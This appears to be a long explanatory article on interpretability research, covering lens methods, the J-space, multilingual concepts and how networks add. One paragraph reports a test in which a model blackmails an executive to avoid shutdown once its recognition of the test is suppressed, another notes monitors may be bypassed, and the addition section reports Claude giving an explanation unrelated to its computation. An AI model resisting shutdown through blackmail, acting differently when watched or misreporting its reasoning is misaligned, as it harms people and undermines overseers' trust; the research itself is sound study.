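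The logit lens also assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption fails badly for some models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, replacing the vector h with Ah + b before the unembedding. They train A and b to match the model's final probabilities while keeping the model's own weights fixed. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens did.

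But a good prediction of the output may not show what a layer has computed. For the toy prompt "the cat", a correction could map the embedding of "the" to its final vector, (−3, 2). The tuned lens would then give "cat" a probability of 0.997 before any layer had run. The knowledge that "cat" follows "the" would be in the correction, because neuron B would not have contributed yet.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report this problem for prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. The tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer. Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses slopes. For a middle vector h(t) at position t, they calculate how much a small change in each coordinate would change each coordinate of the final vector at that position or a later one, t′. They average these tables of slopes,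 called Jacobians, over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

The lens then reads softmax(W_U · norm(Jh)), where W_U is the unembedding matrix. With the identity matrix as J, this is the logit lens.

This gives each token its own direction. If u is the token's unembedding vector, the token's score is u·(Jh) = (Jᵀu)·h, so the direction is Jᵀu. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also includes the fixed rescaling of coordinates that normalisation applies. Normalisation also divides all the scores by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking.

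*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside researchers, which Anthropic published alongside the paper. In one, Nanda explains why slopes might work better than a trained correction. A trained correction picks up everything that usually goes with a vector, including results that later layers have not yet computed. A slope describes a change too small to set off that further processing. He also notes that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later positions. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon afterwards.

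The average may still include a lot of noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that large slopes are concentrated in a small share of position pairs, mainly where a position affects itself and at a few specific positions. It proposes building the lens from only the largest slopes.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models without retraining them. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage.

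The addition formula shows what this result means. If neighbouring layers compute the functions A and B, the normal and swapped orders give

r + A(r) + B(r + A(r)) and r + B(r) + A(r + B(r))

These are equal if neither layer's output depends on what the other adds. Small damage therefore means that neighbouring layers depend little on each other, which is evidence against a strict pipeline in which every layer needs the previous layer's result.

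Computation may still happen in stages that each span several layers, and Lad and colleagues propose four. In the first, early layers combine tokens into words and phrases. In the second, layers build up features of the entities and the task. The third begins in the second half of the model, where the vectors start to align with output tokens as many components add to the prediction. In the fourth, the last layers remove features that would only add noise. The third stage is much like refinement, so the stage and refinement accounts may describe different parts of the same model.

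*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models. Layers in the second half added much less to the residual stream, relative to its size, than layers in the first half, and skipping them had a much smaller effect on later computation. The paper also found no evidence that the models used more of their depth for questions that need more reasoning steps.

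They then trained linear maps from the hidden states of a shallower model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer a quarter of the way through one model corresponded to a layer at the same fraction of the other's depth. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers instead of adding new kinds of work at the end. The result is evidence for refinement in the later layers, although a small addition to the residual stream can still decide an answer.

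### Do multilingual models think in English?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. One of their prompts asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In the middle layers, the lens gave the English word "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese answer, 花, which overtook it only in later layers. The researchers described three phases, in which the vectors move from an input space through a concept space to an output space. They concluded that the concept space lies closer to English than to other languages.

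Many people summarised this as "the model thinks in English". A rival reading is that the middle layers represent a concept shared between languages, and the lens maps it to the nearest token, which is usually English. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents the concept "big" and the second represents the output language, with positive values for Chinese. Let the unembedding vectors be (1.2, −0.5) for "big" and (1, 0.5) for the Chinese 大. The vector (3, 0), which has no language component, gives "big" a logit of 3.6 and 大 a logit of 3. When a later layer adds (0, 2), the logits become 2.6 and 4. The lens shows English first and Chinese later, even though the model never represented an English word. Nanda raises this possibility because English tokens may have slightly longer unembedding vectors.

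In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to change either the concept or the output language in a translation task without changing the other. Replacing a concept's vector with its average over several languages improved the translations, which is hard to explain if the vector has to represent an English word.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that steering vectors worked better when computed from English text than from text in the language the model was using, so the preference for English isn't merely an artefact of the lens. The preference also depends on the training data. Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, found both Japanese and English in the middle layers of models trained on much more Japanese text than Llama 2 was.

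Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" next to the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the directions for these two English tokens with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). They take this to suggest that the model "in some sense" thinks in English. But a concept shared across languages would also explain the result, because the English directions would overlap with that concept, and changing the concept would change the Chinese word.

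An accidental finding in a Chinese model supports the rival reading. Nanda and two collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and gave the model lines of English verse, such as "the drummer boy marched in line," and at the line break the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". The lens can only return single tokens, and Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for such phrases. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English tokens represent the same thing, but that the lens can't show it because their vocabularies have no single token for it.

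The evidence fits the view that Llama 2 and Claude use a set of concepts largely shared across languages, but biased towards English by training on mostly English text. Saying that they "think in English" is therefore too literal.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens to find which of its representations a model can put into words. A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens directions together may cover the whole stream. The researchers therefore define the J-space by sparsity, as every vector that is a sum of at most k J-lens directions with positive weights. They usually set k to no more than 25 and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such sum that an algorithm finds. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

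One experiment tested what the component does by swapping concepts. If the directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap turns the vector (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt names neither animal. On 50 similar questions, the swap produced the answer for the swapped-in concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

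The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer, 8. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' directions. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer.

They also computed concept vectors by averaging activations instead of using the J-lens, and split each vector into its J-space component and the rest. In one task, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The other task consisted of 90 two-step questions.

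| What they swapped | New item among the top five outputs | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |

The part of the concept vectors outside the J-space makes up about 93% of their variance in the first task. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the effect of this part fell to zero in the first task and to 6% in the second. This is the best evidence that the J-space has a special role, because both parts come from the same vector. It also shows why the size of a layer's contribution is a poor guide to its importance.

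### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Another intervention changed only some of the model's behaviour. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. It then named the passage's language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

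Breaking lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting characters, gave a similar result. While Sonnet 4.5 wrapped text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Removing them from a wide band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, but became much worse on translation and summarising. On mathematical word problems, performance fell less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could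 then read intermediate results from the text.

For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. These are dependent steps within one forward pass, so later layers can do more than refine a guess. This doesn't contradict Csordás and colleagues, who studied other models and asked whether longer problems use more layers.

In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. They conclude that recognising the test had partly restrained the model. Nanda is more cautious. Removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is a test, and that alone could change what it does next.

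### What "global workspace" borrows

The psychologist Bernard Baars originated global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity that broadcasts it to all the processors. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the circuits that adjust your posture with a plan for where to go shopping, which you can describe and change.

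Gurnee and colleagues borrow the functional part of the theory. They call representations workspace-like if the model can report them, bring them up when instructed, reason with them and use them in many tasks, while routine processing goes on without them. Philosophers call this kind of availability "access consciousness". The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and *J-Space*, a Hugging Face explainer, likewise concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has it.

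They also looked for structural signs of a workspace:

- Layers: On a scale from 0 to 100, meaningful content appeared at about layer 38. From about layer 92, the lens mostly showed the next token. This is a version of the stage account, with three stages.
- Capacity: About 25 J-lens directions were active at a time. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any comma, and one or two in any single layer.
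- Broadcast: Feed-forward layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that best copied these directions reduced the model's reports of an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its next-token prediction at only 5% of positions.
- Ignition: In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to enter the workspace either fully or not at all. The researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the vector followed the proportions, but from around layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other.

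The ignition measurement doesn't depend on the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at layer 38. The boundary may not hold as well in other models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found a similar but less tidy pattern, with the middle layers seeming to form two or three overlapping bands.

### Doubts about the workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory, call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They also note that the brain's workspace relies on loops that keep content active, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers once. The sequence of layers and the tokens a model writes and rereads may partly make up for this. The J-space also has no units of its own, because its directions use the same coordinates as everything else in the residual stream.

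Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, separate three claims in their commentary. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they think the evidence for it is strong. The second, stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised modules, as the theory requires. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

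Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for a unified stream inconclusive. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on future output, so it should find directions with large effects inside the model even if each works through a different mechanism. They would be more convinced by evidence that attention heads carry the whole J-space accurately. The published figures are averages, so the heads might carry only parts of it.

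Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. His replication on Qwen had mixed results. The multilingual results replicated, and swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thinks may be due to his own errors or to a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that his questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the evidence that the J-space holds intermediate steps comes mainly from Claude, whose weights are not public.

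Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as approximate and incomplete. It can name only concepts that have a single token, and it lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from several different thoughts. They can't interpret some of its readings, and they can't tell whether the first third of the model lacks such concepts or the lens fails there. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They advise against relying on the lens alone to monitor a model, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it, as line-breaking does.

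## Addition, and whether evidence can single out one algorithm

The J-lens showed the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem in Claude Opus 4.5, but not how the model calculated them. Addition is a good case for studying this because there are several known ways to add, and researchers have published competing accounts of how networks do it, some about the same models.

### Adding by turning a clock hand

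The simplest case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised these pairs, but answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

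From the weights, they worked out that the network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the embedding of a supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two numbers as follows:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

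On a twelve-hour clock, w is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which puts it at 30°, the position of 1.

Each possible answer c then gets the logit cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. With one circle the margin is narrow: the right answer, 1, gets a logit of 1, and its neighbour, 2, gets 0.87. The network therefore uses five circles with different step sizes and adds up the logits. If the clock had a second circle with steps of 150°, the right answer would get 2 in total and the next best would get 1.

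The formula with five circles explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. They also found that the trigonometric mechanism formed gradually, before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. For a time, the network contained both the mechanism and the memorised answers.

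### The pizza algorithm

Other networks get the same answers with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention weights were the same for every input. Both represented the numbers as points on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm described above.

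The other network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is (0.68, 0.18), also at 15°. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is (−0.93, −0.25), on the same line but across the centre, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, in two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. It needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

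The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. For 1 and 7 it is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The pizza algorithm should therefore be less certain about numbers on opposite sides of the circle, while the clock should not. Zhong and colleagues tested this and other differences:

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
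|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's slopes for the two inputs | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation of the correct logit among pairs the same distance apart, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The slopes in the left-hand column are nearly identical because the pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

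When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so a formula can fit most of a network's output even if it describes the wrong algorithm. They also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that used neither algorithm. Small changes in width or attention strength could abruptly switch a network from one algorithm to another.

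Clock and pizza may still be two versions of something more general. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and by 4 is 1. Each circle similarly narrows down the answer, and together the circles determine it. This description covers how both algorithms combine the circles, but not how a network adds on any one circle.

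A network can seem to have no neat algorithm because researchers are using the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number appeared to need every frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that only a few frequencies matter when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and a number's logarithm is its position in this list, counting from 0. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their positions, 2 and 3, and finds 5 at position 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network can therefore multiply by adding positions, returning to the start of the list after the last one, as on a clock.

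### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock algorithm in models trained on ordinary text. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They approximated the hidden state of a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call the shape a generalised helix. For 36 + 59, adding the angles on each circle gives:

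| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

The straight-line part distinguishes 95 from 195. The largest circle could identify 95 without the smaller ones, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle for last digits, so a little noise would change the answer.

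To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and patched in the hidden state of a number from another. At the best layer, the real hidden state raised the logit of the other sum's answer by 8.34. The helix approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the best general-purpose approximation with the same number of dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the general-purpose approximation did better than the helix, so the hidden states probably contain structure that the helix leaves out.

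In GPT-J, the researchers traced the sum through three stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14–18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. With all but about 1% of the neurons fixed at their averages, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers also replaced the inputs of these remaining neurons with values calculated from the helices, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

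However, they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, though they suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities. They found a helix for the sum at the last position in all three models, and take this as compelling evidence for the clock. The evidence seems weaker than that, because a model that represents every number as a helix would represent the answer as one even if it had looked the answer up in a memorised table. The helix of the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three, perhaps because of its gated feed-forward layers.

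### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They concluded that the models combine many simple rules, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

Their main results cover Llama 3 8B on all four arithmetic operations. They used patching to find a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 on problems the model answers correctly. In the second half of the model, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. They then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron, for instance, was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights promoted those numbers.

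Several rules can together produce the correct answer even if none of them determines it alone. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron adds 1 to the logits of the numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for 140 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8. Then the correct answer, 158, gets 3, and every other number gets at most 2.

A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where that rule type applied, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected errors to occur where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons promoted the right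 answer a little less strongly.

The 91% depends on rules that Nikankin and colleagues defined after looking at the plots. They counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with a rule was above 60%, so many neurons follow their rule only roughly. They acknowledge that a method without human-defined categories would be better.

### Rough size and last digit

The Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin also traced how it adds 36 and 59. In its attribution graph, made with the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the calculation splits into two parallel paths:

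- The rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model can get this answer without carrying a 1, because the rough path determines the tens digit.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The graph contained none of these steps. Claude was trained on many explanations of addition, but learning to reproduce them doesn't give it access to the features that produced 95. This is only one example, but it shows that a model asked to explain its method can give a standard account of the task that has no connection to what it computed.

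The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside sums. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal, it helped the model predict the year 1995, where the 6 comes from the volume number and the 9 from the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit as its label suggests. The researchers also plotted the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but the graph for 36 + 59 covers only that prompt.

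All three studies concern models that read a number like 36 as one token. Models that read each digit separately may add differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez on transformers that split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different algorithms for different digit positions.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The helix, the heuristics and the two paths could largely describe the same machinery. A neuron that responds to one direction on the circle for last digits would look like a rule about last digits. A neuron that responds to angles near that of 165 on the circle that repeats every 100 numbers would be active for sums from 150 to 180. It would also be active for sums from 50 to 80 unless the straight-line part of the helix suppressed it. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a rule about a range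 of results, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the helix. Claude's exact path also resembles the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, and its rough path resembles the one that repeats every 100.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Whether the whole mechanism counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined. In Marr's terms, the helix account is mainly a claim about representation, and the rules are a claim about which neurons use that representation and how.

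The clock and lookup-table descriptions conflict over how the model gets the last digit of the sum. The clock performs the same multiplication for every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table has a separate entry for 6 and 9. Damaging the clock should affect many pairs, while removing that entry should mainly affect sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The experiment with the years 1995 and 1998 favours a table in Claude. But a transcoder is trained to find features that are rarely active, so it might break one continuous operation into many separate entries. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't observe the multiplication in GPT-J, so the question is open for both models.

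The models' mistakes could help show which method they use. If the rough path is off by more than 5, the answer should have the correct last digit but be off by 10, whether or not the sum needs a carry. A model that used the school method would make this mistake mostly when it failed to carry, so it should rarely make it on 31 + 54, which needs no carry.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

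More experiments may not always settle such disputes. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if ideal data would determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) applied this idea to explanations of networks. They asked whether the usual tests would leave only one explanation even if researchers could run all of them, and they studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

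Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies in the field:

- Circuit first: They ran every possible subnetwork alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron, and found an average of 536 consistent assignments per circuit.
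- Algorithm first: They chose two ways of building XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates when swapped between runs. There were 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

This makes more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible by the paper's definition. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

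Part of the ambiguity comes from describing continuous neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. If activations above 0.25 count as 1, the neuron computes "or". If only activations above 0.75 count, it computes "and". Both labels simplify what the neuron actually computes, which is the average of its inputs. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to test competing explanations. Language models have far more inputs to test explanations against, but they also have far more parts, which allow more competing explanations.

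Méloux and colleagues admit the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The swaps in the algorithm-first strategy come from causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated system. It requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Changing a variable in the algorithm must then have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

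Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first calculates S = a + b and then adds c. The model processes 1 + 2 + 3, and the researcher replaces the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds S with the same part from a run on 4 + 5 + 7. S should now be 9, so the model should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If that part held b + c instead, the answer would be 1 + 12 = 13. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

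S may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually search for a rotation of the hidden state that collects it in a few coordinates. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any kind of map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for most transformers. Another is that every possible output can be reached from some hidden state.

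In outline, the proof works because the map can do the algorithm's calculation. If the hidden state identifies a, b and c, a sufficiently complicated map can decode them, calculate S and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, reversing the map must give a hidden state that makes the network answer 12. Such a state exists, so one can choose a map that gives it when reversed. The proof therefore doesn't require the network itself to calculate a + b.

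Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task of completing a sentence with its indirect object. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. Linear maps avoid the problem, but they would miss information that a network stores non-linearly, such as the second digit in a layered code. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

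### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Even linear methods can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change a model's output as if it had changed a feature, although the model doesn't normally use that direction for the feature.

Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. Changing the second coordinate would affect the verb, but that coordinate is always 0, and the model chooses the verb by some other route. Patching the direction (1, 1) from a run with a plural subject, (1, 0), into a run with a singular one, (−1, 0), replaces only the component along (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the verb may become plural. The patch has connected information the model doesn't use to a pathway that is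 normally inactive.

One warning sign is that replacing both coordinates would have no effect, because it gives (1, 0), where the second coordinate is still 0. Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers need further evidence that a direction is the one the model uses, but they don't reject patching. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such an explanation can still be useful because it lets people predict and control the model. That defence is reasonable if control is the aim, but the method wouldn't then show how the model works when nobody intervenes.

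### Ways to narrow down the explanations

Two papers from 2026 argue that researchers should match their claims to their evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* distinguishes three kinds of evidence: associations (such as those a probe finds), the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular run. An average over many prompts can't show whether Claude would still have answered 95 on this occasion without its feature for 6 and 9, because that is a counterfactual question.

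*Position* (2026) argues that papers often present a good score as if it established a causal claim. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 reproduces most of the model's behaviour, but another circuit might do so too. The paper recommends that researchers state the assumptions under which their evidence would support only their explanation, test at least one of them, and say how their conclusions would change if an assumption were false.

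Another option is to restrict the allowed explanations. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as the Pythia models trained. Researchers would therefore learn more by reporting the simplest map that works, and comparing it with the one needed for random weights, than by reporting a high score from a complicated map. But preferring simplicity won't always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account.

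Requiring predictions about new inputs is a stronger test if the rival explanations predict different things. The clock and the pizza give the same answers to most sums, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart because only the pizza should have trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. More examples wouldn't separate two explanations that agree on every input and every intervention.

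One can also accept that several explanations are valid. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that use different basic quantities but give the same predictions. For GPT-J, a helix and a set of neuron-level rules could both be correct in this sense. The clock would still be an incorrect description of Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, because that network's logits depend on how far apart the two numbers are, and the clock formula has no term for that distance.

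## Whole-model descriptions, from next-token predictor to world model

An account of how a model adds 36 and 59 covers a tiny part of what the model does. In public debate, people more often use short descriptions of the whole model, such as "it only predicts the next token" or "it has a world model". Most of these descriptions are true in some sense, and people disagree mainly about what follows from them.

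### "It only predicts the next token"

This phrase can refer to the training objective, the output or the process in between. The objective in pretraining, the first stage of training, is to reduce

−Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

over a huge collection of text. The output of one forward pass is a probability for every possible next token, however developers train the model afterwards. The phrase is accurate for both.

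The best prediction of the next word can depend on later words, so calling a model a next-token predictor doesn't imply that it computes nothing about later words, though listeners often infer this. Suppose the likely ways to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" are "an accountant" (0.6), "a bookkeeper" (0.3) and "an auditor" (0.1). The right probability for "an" is then 0.7, and one way to arrive at it is to work out the nouns first.

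Pretraining also rewards computing information that only becomes useful later. Later positions can attend to earlier hidden states, so an error in predicting the last word of a line can change the weights that produce the hidden state before the line's first word.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose study of Claude 3.5 Haiku also covered addition, examined how the model writes a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, picking a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. But in the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers tested these features with interventions:

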